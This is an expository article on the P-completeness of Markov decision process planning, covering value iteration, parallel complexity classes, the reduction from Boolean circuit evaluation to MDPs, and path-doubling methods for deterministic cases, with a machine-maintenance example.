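# P-completeness of Markov decision process planning and the limits of parallel speedup

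## Markov decision processes and the measurement of parallel time

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the decision-maker sees the current state, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The process then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs for problems such as stock control and machine maintenance, and much of automated planning and reinforcement learning in artificial intelligence is based on them. Planning in an MDP means finding the best way to act when all the probabilities and costs are known.

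A single processor can plan in a Markov decision process (MDP) in time that grows only moderately with the length of the MDP's description. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) gave strong reason to think that even a very large number of processors working at once cannot plan dramatically faster. Their result belongs to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them. Stating it exactly requires definitions from decision theory and parallel computing.

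### States, actions and policies

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) defines an MDP by a finite set of N states, a finite set of M actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a cost c(s, a) for taking that action there. Some writers use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The process is called "Markov" because how it reached state s does not affect what follows.

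Complexity theory measures running time against the length n of the input, so it matters how an MDP is encoded. The standard assumption is an explicit table that lists every state and gives every transition probability as a rational number. For N states and M actions, the table has N × N × M probabilities, which is ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. With this encoding, n is at least as large as the number of states. Descriptions by rules or variables can be far shorter, which makes the same running time much larger relative to n.

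The definitions below use the example of a workshop with one machine, which is either good or worn each morning. The owner can run the machine as it is or service it first.

| State | Action | Cost today | Chance of good tomorrow | Chance of worn tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | Service | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Worn | Run | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Worn | Service | 5 | 1 | 0 |

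A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the rule may also depend on how many steps remain. In the workshop, "run when good, service when worn" is a policy. The owner could also use a policy that follows this rule every day except the last.

### What counts as the best policy

A policy incurs a cost at each step, so a planner must combine these costs into a single value to compare policies. Three objectives are standard for this.

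Under the finite-horizon objective the process runs for T steps, and the planner minimises the expected total cost over those steps.

Under the infinite-horizon discounted objective, the process can run forever. The planner minimises the expected sum of the costs, with the cost at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 counts as 0.9 at step 1 and about 0.35 at step 10.

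The long-run average cost also applies to a process without end, but it weighs all steps equally. It is the limit, as T grows, of the expected total cost over T steps divided by T. Littman and colleagues observe that this criterion avoids a seemingly arbitrary discount factor but is harder to analyze.

For the discounted objective, a theorem of Richard Bellman guarantees that some policy that ignores the date is optimal from every starting state. With a finite horizon, such a policy may not exist, as the workshop will show.

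### Value iteration

Finding the best policy by trying them all is impractical even for small problems. With M actions, N states and T steps, there are M^(NT) policies if the choice of action may depend on the time step as well as the state. Two actions, twenty states and ten steps give 2²⁰⁰ policies.

Value iteration, which is also due to Bellman, avoids the enumeration by working backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) stand for the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state s with k steps to go. With no steps left there is nothing more to pay, so V₀(s) = 0 for every state. After that,

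Vₖ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all states s′. The bracket holds the cost of taking action a now and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Its second term averages the best later costs over the states to which the action may lead. The action that attains the minimum is the right one to take in state s with k steps to go.

In the workshop, with one day left, only today's cost matters:

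- V₁(good) = min(1, 3) = 1, by running the machine.
- V₁(worn) = min(4, 5) = 4, again by running it.

With two days left, each action's cost today is joined by the expected value of tomorrow's state:

- In the good state, running costs 1 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 3.5 and servicing costs 3 + 1 = 4, so V₂(good) = 3.5.
- In the worn state, running costs 4 + 4 = 8 and servicing costs 5 + 1 = 6, so V₂(worn) = 6.

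Servicing a worn machine on the last day wastes money, since nobody will use it afterward. Servicing it a day earlier costs an extra 1 but saves 3 the next day. Because the best action can change from one day to the next, a policy for a finite horizon has to take account of the date.

For the discounted objective, the equation has a factor γ in front of the sum. The owner can then repeat the step indefinitely, and each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the workshop's values settle at about 22.4 for a good machine and 25.2 for a worn one, and the best policy is to run the machine when good and service it when worn. This policy also gives the best long-run average. The machine is then good on two days out of three, so the average daily cost is ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 5 = 7/3.

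According to Littman and colleagues, one round takes on the order of MN² arithmetic operations, because the computer adds N terms for each pair of state and action, with N states and M actions. Planning over a finite horizon of T steps requires only T rounds, a modest amount of computing compared with checking 2²⁰⁰ policies.

### A yes-or-no version of planning

Complexity theory mostly classifies yes-or-no questions, because they are easy to compare with one another. Adding a threshold is the usual way to turn a minimisation task into such a question. For planning, the input becomes an MDP, an objective, a starting state and a number B, and the question is whether the optimal expected cost from that state is at most B. For a worn machine with two days to go, the answer is yes if B = 6 and no if B = 5.

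This step loses some information, so we should check that the loss does no harm. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) discuss the danger in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, a textbook on problems that seem to resist parallel solution, using the example of finding the largest flow that a network of pipes can carry. Someone who can only ask "is the maximum below k?" can find a maximum of m binary digits by repeated halving, but this takes m questions, and each depends on the answer to the one before. A fast parallel method for the threshold question therefore does not obviously yield a fast parallel method for finding the maximum.

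A hardness result needs only the opposite direction. A parallel machine that computes the optimal cost quickly can compare it with B in very little extra time. So if the threshold question cannot be solved quickly in parallel, neither can the problem of computing the optimal cost. The same is true of finding an optimal policy, because the expected cost of a fixed policy can be computed quickly in parallel.

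### A machine with many processors

The usual theoretical model of a parallel computer is the parallel random access machine, or PRAM. It has as many ordinary processors as the algorithm needs, all connected to one shared memory. Each processor has some private memory and can read its own identifying number. The processors run in synchronized time steps, and in each step every processor may read one cell of the shared memory, carry out one simple operation and write one cell. Versions of the model differ in how they handle two processors accessing the same cell at once. Greenlaw and colleagues use a version in which many processors may read a cell at once but only one may write to it. This choice does not affect the very coarse classification that follows.

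A PRAM gives every processor access to a common memory in a single time step. No real machine can do this, as Blelloch and Maggs acknowledge in their survey chapter *Parallel Algorithms*. Signals take time to travel, and messages interfere with each other. The idealization is useful for an argument about the limits of parallelism, because a problem that stays slow on a machine without communication delays will not become fast on one that has them.

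Work and depth describe a parallel algorithm independently of any particular machine. Work is the total number of elementary operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, which is the running time when processors are unlimited.

Adding a list of numbers shows the difference. A single processor keeps a running total, so each addition depends on the previous one, and n numbers require a chain of n − 1 additions. A parallel machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one sum remains. Blelloch and Maggs draw this scheme for 16 numbers, with eight additions in the first round, then four, two and one, for a work of 15 and a depth of 4. In general, the work is still n − 1, but the depth falls to about log₂ n. Adding 2²⁰ numbers, or about a million, takes 20 rounds.

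The speedup came from rearranging the calculation. Keeping a running total is a sequential procedure, but the sum does not depend on the order of addition. A long chain of dependent steps in one algorithm is therefore poor evidence that the problem requires one.

Brent's theorem relates work and depth to running time on a limited number of processors. An algorithm with work W and depth D runs on P processors in time on the order of W/P + D. Adding those 2²⁰ numbers with 1,024 processors takes 1,033 rounds, nearly all of them due to the W/P term. With 2¹⁹ (about half a million) processors, it takes 20 rounds, which equals the depth, and any additional processors would be idle.

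Much of the work in value iteration can be done in parallel. Take the MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions, and a horizon of 1,000 steps. Within one round, the machine can treat all states and actions at the same time. It needs one step for the multiplications, ten to add up 1,000 products, one to add the immediate cost and four to find the smallest of ten results. One round therefore has a depth of 16 and a work of about 20 million operations. But each round needs the values from the previous one, so the rounds must run in sequence, and the whole calculation has a work of about 20 billion and a depth of 16,000. This is enough work to keep more than a million processors busy, but no number of processors can bring the time for this method below 16,000 steps, or below 32,000 if the horizon doubles. It remains unclear whether a different procedure could avoid the chain of rounds, as one can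 for the running total.

### The classes P and NC

Complexity theory groups problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that one processor can answer in time bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or 5n³. Researchers customarily treat P as the class of problems solvable in practice, but this is a rough approximation, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial.

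The class NC is the parallel counterpart of P. A problem belongs to NC if a PRAM can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors polynomial in n. NC is short for "Nick's class", a name Stephen Cook chose in honour of Nick Pippenger, who had studied circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth.

The logarithm makes this standard demanding. For the table of ten million probabilities above, log₂ n is about 23 if each entry counts as a single symbol, and (log₂ n)² is about 540. But the standard describes how time grows with n, so it can mislead at ordinary sizes. When n is a million, (log₂ n)⁵ is about 3.1 million, which is more than n. An NC algorithm with a large exponent may therefore be slower than a plain sequential one on every input that arises in practice.

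Without polynomially many processors, almost no problem would satisfy the definition of NC, because parallel time can never be less than the best sequential time divided by the number of processors. Reducing a polynomial time to a power of a logarithm therefore takes a polynomial number of processors. The definition does not require the processors to be used efficiently. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of sorting n items with n² processors, which compare every pair of items at once. Each item's place in the order is then the number of items it exceeds, a sum that takes about log n rounds to compute. This method qualifies for NC even though it does far more work than a good sequential sort, which needs only about n log n operations.

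Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate polynomially many by carrying out their steps one after another. Whether every problem in P also has an NC algorithm is an open question. It has been very hard to prove directly that a particular problem in P needs a long time on every parallel machine, so the theory instead compares the difficulty of problems with one another.

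### Reductions and P-complete problems

A reduction from problem A to problem L is a procedure that turns each input x of A into an input f(x) of L with the same yes-or-no answer. An algorithm for L can then solve A by first computing f(x). The procedure's computing power must be limited for this comparison to be useful. If it were allowed polynomial time, it could solve any problem A in P itself and then output an input of L already known to have the same answer.

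A log-space reduction prevents this by restricting memory. The translating machine can read its input any number of times and write an output that it cannot read back, but its working memory holds only a constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough for a fixed number of counters and pointers into the input, and little else.

This restriction suits the study of parallelism because a parallel machine can carry out any log-space reduction in NC time. A log-space machine has only polynomially many possible configurations on a given input. The parallel machine assigns a processor to each configuration and records in a table which configuration comes next. Looking up the table twice gives the configuration two steps ahead. Replacing each entry with that result and repeating the process gives the configuration four steps ahead, then eight. The log-space machine must halt within polynomially many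 steps, since otherwise it would repeat a configuration and loop forever. A number of doublings proportional to log n therefore covers its entire run.

A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P has a log-space reduction to it. Cook found the first such problem in the early 1970s, while studying memory rather than parallel machines. In 1975 Richard Ladner showed that the circuit value problem, the most useful of these problems, is P-complete. It asks whether a given Boolean circuit outputs true for given input values.

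A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT from inputs or earlier gates. For example, a small circuit can compute "(x and y) or not z". When x is true, y is false and z is true, the AND and NOT gates both give false, so the output is false. Changing z to false makes the output true. A single processor can evaluate any circuit in one pass by computing each gate after the gates that feed it, so circuit evaluation is in P. Multiple processors can evaluate gates in parallel if the gates do not depend on each other. But a circuit of n gates may contain a chain nearly n gates long, in which case evaluating the circuit level by level saves almost no time.

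This simple task is as hard to parallelise as anything in P because circuits can simulate computers. Any computation that finishes in polynomial time can be turned into a circuit with a row of gates for each step. The row holds the contents of the machine's memory after that step, and each bit in it depends on a few bits in the row above. The last row holds the answer. John Savage showed in 1972 that t steps of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, fit into a circuit with on the order of t² gates. Ladner then observed that a translator with logarithmic memory can write this circuit down, because the rows all follow one pattern and the translator only has to keep track of its position.

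Suppose someone found an NC algorithm for a P-complete problem L. Let A be any problem in P, and let x be an input of length n. A parallel machine can first translate x into an instance f(x) of L, in time bounded by a power of log n, and then run the NC algorithm on f(x). The length of f(x) is polynomial in n, say at most nᶜ. Because the logarithm of nᶜ is only c times log n, the second stage also takes time bounded by a power of log n. The number of processors it needs is polynomial in nᶜ, and therefore polynomial in n. Hence A lies in NC. Since A could be any problem in P, P would equal NC.

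Greenlaw and colleagues, like most complexity theorists, believe that NC and P differ. If they do, no P-complete problem has an NC algorithm, so a proof of P-completeness is strong but conditional evidence that a problem has none. To prove a new problem P-complete, it is enough to show that it is in P and that the circuit value problem has a log-space reduction to it, because every problem in P has a log-space reduction to the circuit value problem and log-space reductions compose.

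Planning from an explicit table meets the first of these requirements. Value iteration solves the finite-horizon case in polynomial time, provided that T is at most polynomial in the size of the table. Linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, solves the infinite-horizon discounted and long-run average-cost cases in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that MDP planning is P-complete in all three cases.

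## How an MDP can evaluate any Boolean circuit

When Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied MDP planning, two better-known optimisation problems were already known to be P-complete. Greenlaw and colleagues record that David Dobkin, Richard Lipton and Steven Reiss reduced every problem in P to linear programming, and that Leslie Goldschlager, Ralph Shaw and John Staples did the same for finding the largest flow through a network.

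Neither result settled the matter for MDPs. A planner can rewrite a discounted or average-cost MDP as a linear program, but this only shows that MDPs are no harder than linear programs. The resulting programs have a special form, and special cases are often easier, so Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked whether planning was easier than linear programming. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that planning is no easier to solve fast in parallel. The proof is a short reduction from the circuit value problem.

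### From gates to states

Take a Boolean circuit that has only AND and OR gates, each with two inputs. Count the input values as gates too, and let k be the total. The MDP has one state for each gate and one extra state where the process ends up. It starts at the output gate and moves backwards through the circuit, from each gate to one of the two that feed it, until it arrives at an input value. The rules are as follows:

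- At an OR gate the planner has two actions, each of which leads with certainty to one of the gate's inputs. Both are free.
- At an AND gate there is only one action. It is also free, and it leads to either input with probability 1/2.
- A true input costs 0 and a false input costs 1. Both lead to the final state.
- The process stays in the final state at no further cost.

The horizon is k steps. A circuit has no loops, so the process never visits a gate twice and always reaches an input and incurs the cost there within k steps. The yes-or-no question is whether the optimal expected cost from the output gate is at most 0.

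The AND gate must have a single action. If the planner could choose there as well, it would steer away from a false input, and the gate would behave like an OR. (The catalogue entry for this problem in Greenlaw and colleagues lists two decisions at an AND gate, which is a misprint.)

These rules determine the optimal cost at every gate. The cost is 0 at a true input and 1 at a false one. At an OR gate it is the smaller of the two inputs' costs, and at an AND gate it is the average of the two inputs' costs. If 0 stands for true and any positive number for false, the minimum computes OR and the average computes AND.

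NOT gates do not fit this scheme. Raising the cost of a later state can never lower the optimal cost of an earlier one, so no state can turn a high cost into a low one. Goldschlager found a way to remove NOT gates from any circuit. Greenlaw and colleagues call it double-railed logic. Each gate v gets a partner v̄ that always has the opposite value. If v is "a and b", then v̄ is "ā or b̄", because "a and b" is false exactly when a or b is false. Similarly, if v is "a or b", then v̄ is "ā and b̄". If v is "not a", then v takes the value of ā, and v̄ takes the value of a. The translator supplies each input value together with its opposite. The new circuit is about twice as large and contains no NOT gates.

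### A small circuit worked through

The circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, with x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true, has three inputs and two gates, so k = 5 and the MDP has six states.

| State | Action | Cost today | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate (start) | Only action | 0 | OR gate or x₃, with chance 1/2 each |
| OR gate | Choose x₁ | 0 | x₁ |
| OR gate | Choose x₂ | 0 | x₂ |
| x₁ (true) | Only action | 0 | Final state |
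| x₂ (false) | Only action | 1 | Final state |
| x₃ (true) | Only action | 0 | Final state |
| Final state | Only action | 0 | Final state |

From the AND gate, the process moves to x₃ half the time and incurs no cost. The other half, it moves to the OR gate, where the planner chooses x₁ and again incurs no cost. The optimal cost is 0, so the circuit evaluates to true.

If x₃ is false instead, the only change in the table is that x₃ has cost 1. The planner can still achieve a cost of 0 at the OR gate, but it has no control over the AND gate, so the optimal cost is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 1/2, and the circuit evaluates to false.

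Suppose value iteration runs on such an MDP with x₁ and x₂ false and x₃ true. With one step to go, the OR gate has cost 0, because the process cannot reach an input in time to incur a cost there. With two steps to go, its cost is 1, since both choices now lead to a false input. The AND gate depends on the OR gate's value from the previous round, so it still has cost 0 with two steps to go and reaches its correct value of 1/2 only with three. The values become correct one level at a time, starting from the inputs, so value iteration on these MDPs amounts to evaluating the circuit level by level. A general method for skipping rounds would therefore also be a method for skipping levels in an arbitrary circuit.

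### Why cost 0 means true

The claim to prove is that the optimal cost is 0 if and only if the circuit's output is true.

Suppose first that the output is true. At each true OR gate, let the planner move to a true input, which exists because an OR gate is true only if at least one of its inputs is. At a true AND gate both inputs are true, so the random move also leads to a true gate. Since the process starts at a true gate, every gate it visits is true, and it always ends at a true circuit input, where the cost is 0. The expected cost is therefore 0, and no policy can do better because no cost in the MDP is negative.

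Suppose instead that the output is false. At a false OR gate both inputs are false, so either action leads to a false gate. At a false AND gate at least one input is false, and the process moves to it with probability at least 1/2. Whatever the planner does, the process can therefore move from one false gate to the next until it reaches a false input and incurs a cost of 1. If no route through the circuit passes more than m AND gates, this happens with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ. Every policy, including those that choose at random or take account of the route so far, therefore has an expected cost of at least 2⁻ᵐ > 0.

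The same construction shows that choosing a single action can be as hard as computing the optimal cost. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) states the planning problem as deciding whether a given action is optimal in the first step. To show that this problem is also hard, we keep the whole double-railed circuit, in which the output gate v has a partner v̄ with the opposite value. We then add a new starting state with two zero-cost actions, one leading to v and the other to v̄, and lengthen the horizon by one step. Exactly one of v and v̄ is true, so the optimal cost is always 0 and only one action achieves it. That action is the one leading to v if the original circuit is true and the one leading to v̄ if it is false, so finding the optimal first action requires evaluating the circuit.

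### A translator with very little memory

To be a log-space reduction, the translation must run on a machine with logarithmic memory. The machine uses three counters to go through every combination of state, action and next state, and writes one probability for each. It looks up the current state's gate in the circuit description, checks the gate's type and two inputs, and writes 0, 1/2 or 1. If the format requires two actions in every state, it writes the single action of an AND gate or an input twice. It reads the input values to set the costs and counts the gates to set the horizon. The small circuit above gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 probabilities. For a circuit with a million gates, each state counter takes about 20 bits.

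Storing the value of every gate in that circuit would take a million bits, but the translator doesn't compute these values. It only copies the wiring. Removing the NOT gates is also mechanical. Greenlaw and colleagues replace gate i with gates 2i + 2 and 2i + 3, so the translator can find any gate's partner by simple arithmetic on its number. Together, the two steps form a log-space reduction from the circuit value problem to planning.

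### Discounted and average costs

The same MDP works for the discounted objective. The process now runs forever, but after it leaves an input it stays in the final state at zero cost. If the circuit is true, the optimal cost is still 0. If it is false, the process still incurs a cost of 1 with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ, and discounting multiplies that cost by at least γᵏ. The optimal cost is then at least γᵏ · 2⁻ᵐ, which is positive for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the small circuit with only x₃ false, the process incurs the cost at step 1, so with γ = 0.9 the optimal cost is ½ · 0.9 = 0.45.

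Exact planning is therefore P-complete at every fixed discount factor, including small ones. Heavy discounting does not make the problem easy, because an exact answer can depend on very small costs in the distant future. At γ = 1/2 the effective horizon is only about two steps, but a cost incurred a hundred steps away, though multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, can still determine whether the optimal cost is exactly 0.

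The long-run average cost requires a modified MDP. In the original, the process incurs a cost at most once, and a single cost averaged over infinitely many steps is 0 whether the circuit is true or false. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis therefore send the process from each input back to the output gate, so that it passes through the circuit repeatedly. They also start from a circuit in which every path from the output gate to an input has the same length. If each pass takes L steps, the long-run average is the expected cost of one pass divided by L.

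The small circuit has routes of different lengths, because x₃ feeds the AND gate directly while x₁ and x₂ go through the OR gate. Adding a gate that outputs x₃ unchanged makes the routes equal, so every pass takes three steps. If only x₃ is false, the optimal average is ½ ÷ 3 = 1/6 per step. If x₃ is true instead, the optimal average is 0.

In a large circuit, the translator would have to compute how many such gates to insert on each wire. That number depends on the layout of the whole circuit and looks too hard to compute in logarithmic memory. Greenlaw and colleagues avoid the problem by stacking about n/2 copies of an n-gate circuit in layers, so that every wire runs from one layer to the next. The early copies may contain wrong values, but the errors disappear over successive layers, and the last copy is correct throughout. The resulting circuit has on the order of n² gates, which is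 still polynomial.

Giving every pass the same length makes the average cost easy to calculate, but the proof doesn't require it. Every pass through a false circuit has an expected cost of at least 2⁻ᵐ and takes at most k steps, so the average cost per step is at least 2⁻ᵐ/k. Without the extra gate, a pass through the small circuit with x₃ false takes 2.5 steps on average, and the long-run cost per step is still positive, at 1/5 instead of 1/6.

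### Why planning is still in P

For a finite horizon, value iteration runs in polynomial time only if the number of rounds and the bit length of the numbers both grow at most polynomially with the input size.

The input format limits the number of steps. In the version that Greenlaw and colleagues catalogue, costs and probabilities may change from one step to the next, so the table has a separate part for each step and the horizon T cannot exceed the length of the input. (The translator above writes the same part k times.) If the process follows the same rules at every step, one part is enough, and T could be written in binary, so a short input could specify exponentially many steps. Balaji and colleagues point out that the 1987 theorem covers only horizons of polynomial size.

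Let D be a common denominator of all the costs and probabilities in the table. After one round every value is a whole number divided by D, and after T rounds it is a whole number divided by Dᵀ. The length of the denominator grows by the same amount each round, so it remains polynomial.

When the process runs forever, value iteration approaches the optimal values without necessarily reaching them, and the proof of membership in P uses linear programming. For the discounted objective, Littman and colleagues write the program with one variable v(s) for each state s. The task is to maximise the sum of all the v(s), subject to

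v(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

for every state s and action a. With N states and M actions, there are N variables and NM constraints.

The planner wants low costs but maximises the sum of the v(s) because the constraints make each v(s) a lower bound on the expected discounted cost of any policy starting from s. The constraints require v(s) to be at most the current step's cost plus the discounted average of v at the next step. Applying this inequality repeatedly for t steps bounds v(s) by the expected discounted cost of those steps plus a remainder multiplied by γᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The optimal costs also satisfy all the constraints, so they are the largest values allowed, and maximising the sum finds them.

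The workshop from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, gives a program with two variables and four constraints:

- v(good) ≤ 1 + 0.45 · v(good) + 0.45 · v(worn), for running a good machine
- v(good) ≤ 3 + 0.9 · v(good), for servicing it
- v(worn) ≤ 4 + 0.9 · v(worn), for running a worn machine
- v(worn) ≤ 5 + 0.9 · v(good), for servicing it

The second and third constraints only require that v(good) be at most 30 and v(worn) at most 40. The first and fourth are tighter, and solving them as equations gives 22.4 and 25.2, the values that value iteration approached. The constraints that hold with equality also identify the optimal policy.

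A linear program for the average cost can use as variables the long-run share of steps that the process spends in each state taking each action. The shares must add up to 1, and the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The program minimises the average cost under these conditions. In the workshop, the best shares are 2/3 for running a good machine and 1/3 for servicing a worn one, as before. This form is enough when the planner can get from every state to every other. The general case needs more variables but is still a linear program of polynomial size.

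Littman and colleagues cite algorithms by Leonid Khachiyan and Narendra Karmarkar that solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and the length of the coefficients. Both infinite-horizon problems are therefore in P. Littman and colleagues add that because linear programming is also P-complete, a fast parallel algorithm for either MDPs or linear programs would yield one for the other.

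### What makes these MDPs hard

The reduction uses only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 and the costs 0 and 1. Other positive probabilities would work in place of 1/2. If the process moved from an AND gate to one input with probability 0.99 and to the other with probability 0.01, the optimal cost would still be 0 for a true circuit and positive for a false one.

The MDPs in the proof use only small, simple numbers, so planning remains P-complete even when MDPs are restricted to such numbers. In contrast, Greenlaw and colleagues describe a reduction from circuits to maximum flow in which the pipe leaving gate i has capacity 2ⁱ, so the capacities grow exponentially with the number of gates. When the capacities are small, fast randomized parallel algorithms can solve maximum flow.

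The difficulty lies in deciding whether the planner can avoid certain states with probability 1. For this question, it does not matter whether chance or a hostile opponent chooses at the AND gates, because a planner who must never reach a false input has to be prepared for every possible move in either case. The MDP is therefore equivalent to a two-player game in which the planner moves at OR gates and the opponent moves at AND gates. The planner can force a win exactly when the circuit evaluates to true.

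*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) studies questions of this kind, which ask only whether an event has probability 1 or a probability above 0. Deciding whether a policy can avoid bad states with probability 1 is P-complete even when the planner always sees the current state. Deciding whether some policy has any chance of reaching a given state is much easier, because it only requires checking whether a path of possible moves leads there, which parallel machines can do quickly.

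Although the numbers in the table are simple, the optimal costs can be extremely small. Suppose a circuit computes the AND of 1,024 inputs by combining the first two, then adding the others one at a time. If only the first input is false, the process must by chance branch toward it at all 1,023 gates before it incurs any cost, so the optimal cost is 2⁻¹⁰²³. Arranging the same gates as a balanced tree reduces the depth to ten and raises the optimal cost to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one thousandth. The tree also takes only ten rounds to evaluate in parallel.

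Nobody knows how to flatten an arbitrary circuit in this way, and a fast parallel method would prove that NC equals P. Deep circuits are the ones that are hard to evaluate in parallel, and in a circuit of depth d the gap between true and false can shrink to 2^(-d). The proof therefore applies to finding the exact optimum and does not rule out a fast parallel method that allows a small error.

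## Why planning parallelises when chance or choice is absent

In the reduction from circuits to MDPs, the planner chooses the next state at an OR gate, and the next state is random at an AND gate. If every gate is an OR, the output is true exactly when some route leads from the output back to a true input. If every gate is an AND, the output is false exactly when some route leads back to a false input. Parallel machines can quickly check whether such a route exists, so they can quickly evaluate a circuit with only one type of gate.

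*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves in four theorems that planning for MDPs without chance is in NC for all three objectives. Computing the expected cost of a fixed policy, which involves chance but no choice, is also in NC. The methods for both cases compute the effect of two steps, then four, then eight, so they need far fewer rounds than there are steps.

### Shortest paths by doubling

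*The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012) treats an MDP without chance as a network, with states as nodes and actions as directed edges. Planning over T steps then means finding the route of exactly T edges with the lowest total edge weight.

Suppose the machine in the workshop wears predictably. A day of running turns a good machine into a fair one and a fair machine into a worn one, and a worn machine stays worn. Running costs 1 when the machine is good, 2 when it is fair and 6 when it is worn. Servicing costs 5 whatever the machine's condition and makes it good by the next morning.

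Value iteration needs eight rounds to plan eight days. Path doubling needs three. Let Aₖ(x, y) be the lowest cost of getting from state x to state y in exactly k steps, or infinity if this is impossible. A route of 2k steps passes through some state z at its midpoint. Its two halves can be optimised separately once z is fixed, so

A₂ₖ(x, y) = min over z of [ Aₖ(x, z) + Aₖ(z, y) ].

This formula has the same form as matrix multiplication. The ordinary product of two matrices A and B has entries Σ_z A(x, z) · B(z, y). Here addition replaces multiplication, and taking the minimum replaces addition. The description of the machine gives the costs for one day, and three such products give the costs for two, four and eight days.

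| From | To | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 5 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Good | Fair | 1 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Good | Worn | ∞ | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Fair | Good | 5 | 7 | 13 | 23 |
| Fair | Fair | ∞ | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fair | Worn | 2 | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| Worn | Good | 5 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Worn | Fair | ∞ | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Worn | Worn | 6 | 12 | 13 | 22 |

A machine that goes from good to worn in eight days can be good, fair or worn after four days. The total costs for these three cases are 12 + 9 = 21, 9 + 10 = 19 and 9 + 13 = 22, so the entry is the minimum, 19. This is also the lowest of the three eight-day costs starting from a good machine, so it is the optimal cost when the final condition does not matter. The owner achieves it by running the machine for two days, servicing it on the third, and repeating this until the eight days end.

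Doubling gives the right answer because grouping the plan's steps differently does not change the result, so they can be combined in pairs, like the numbers in a long sum. This works because adding a number to the smaller of two others is the same as adding it to both and then taking the smaller: a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

The costs and moves may also change from day to day. The machine then starts with T different matrices and multiplies neighbouring pairs until one remains. By Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's count, this takes about Tn³ processors and time proportional to log T · log n for n states. The first round has T/2 products. Each product has n² entries, and each entry is the smallest of n sums, one for each midpoint, so each product requires n³ sums. Finding the smallest of n sums takes about log n steps, and there are about log T rounds.

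If the rules are the same every day, each round of doubling needs only one product, and n³ processors are enough. With 1,000 states, ten actions and a horizon of 1,024 steps, value iteration on a deterministic MDP has a depth of about 5,120, because each round takes one step for the additions and four to find the smallest of ten results. Doubling has ten rounds of eleven steps, for a depth of 110, but it does about 20 billion operations, compared with 20 million for value iteration. By Brent's theorem, doubling is faster only with more than about four million processors.

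Planning usually requires finding the actions as well as the optimal cost. Finding the actions requires the optimal costs for every number of remaining days, and a parallel scan computes them all. *Temporal Parallelisation of the HJB Equation and Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) describes the scan as two sweeps over a binary tree. The upward sweep combines neighbouring blocks of steps into larger ones, and the downward sweep uses those blocks to compute the results for all the intermediate times. Together the sweeps take on the order of log T rounds. *Temporal Parallelisation of Dynamic Programming and Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) applies the scan to the midpoint rule above and then computes the best actions for all the time steps at once.

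That paper also covers systems whose state is a list of real numbers, such as a position and a speed. A table of all pairs of states would be infinite, but if the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, a few matrices describe the lowest cost between any two states, and combining two such descriptions gives another of the same size. Engineers also use the midpoint rule to reconstruct the most probable path of a moving object from noisy measurements, as in *Temporal parallelisation of continuous-time maximum-a-posteriori trajectory estimation* (2025). The measurements involve chance, but they are already known when the calculation starts, so finding the most probable path is again a shortest-path problem.

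### Routes that never end

When a deterministic process with n states runs forever, a policy that does not depend on the time step eventually returns it to a state it has already visited, and the process then repeats the same cycle. Every such policy therefore produces a path of fewer than n steps followed by a cycle of at most n steps, so the planner only has to find the best combination of path and cycle.

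For the discounted objective, let Dₖ(x, y) be the lowest discounted cost of getting from x to y in exactly k steps. The doubling rule needs one change, because costs in the second part of a route occur later:

Dⱼ₊ₖ(x, y) = min over z of [ Dⱼ(x, z) + γʲ · Dₖ(z, y) ].

A parallel machine can compute these costs for all lengths up to n in about log n rounds, since each round doubles the range of lengths covered. Repeating a cycle of length k from y forever has cost Dₖ(y, y) / (1 − γᵏ). The machine computes this for every state and every length, keeps the lowest-cost cycle at each state, and adds the lowest cost of reaching that state. There are only polynomially many combinations, so it can compare them all at once.

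With γ = 0.9, the predictable machine's three-day cycle costs 1 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 5 = 6.85 the first time, and 6.85 / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 25.3 if repeated forever. Servicing it every second day costs 5.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 28.9. The three-day cycle is the best policy for a good machine.

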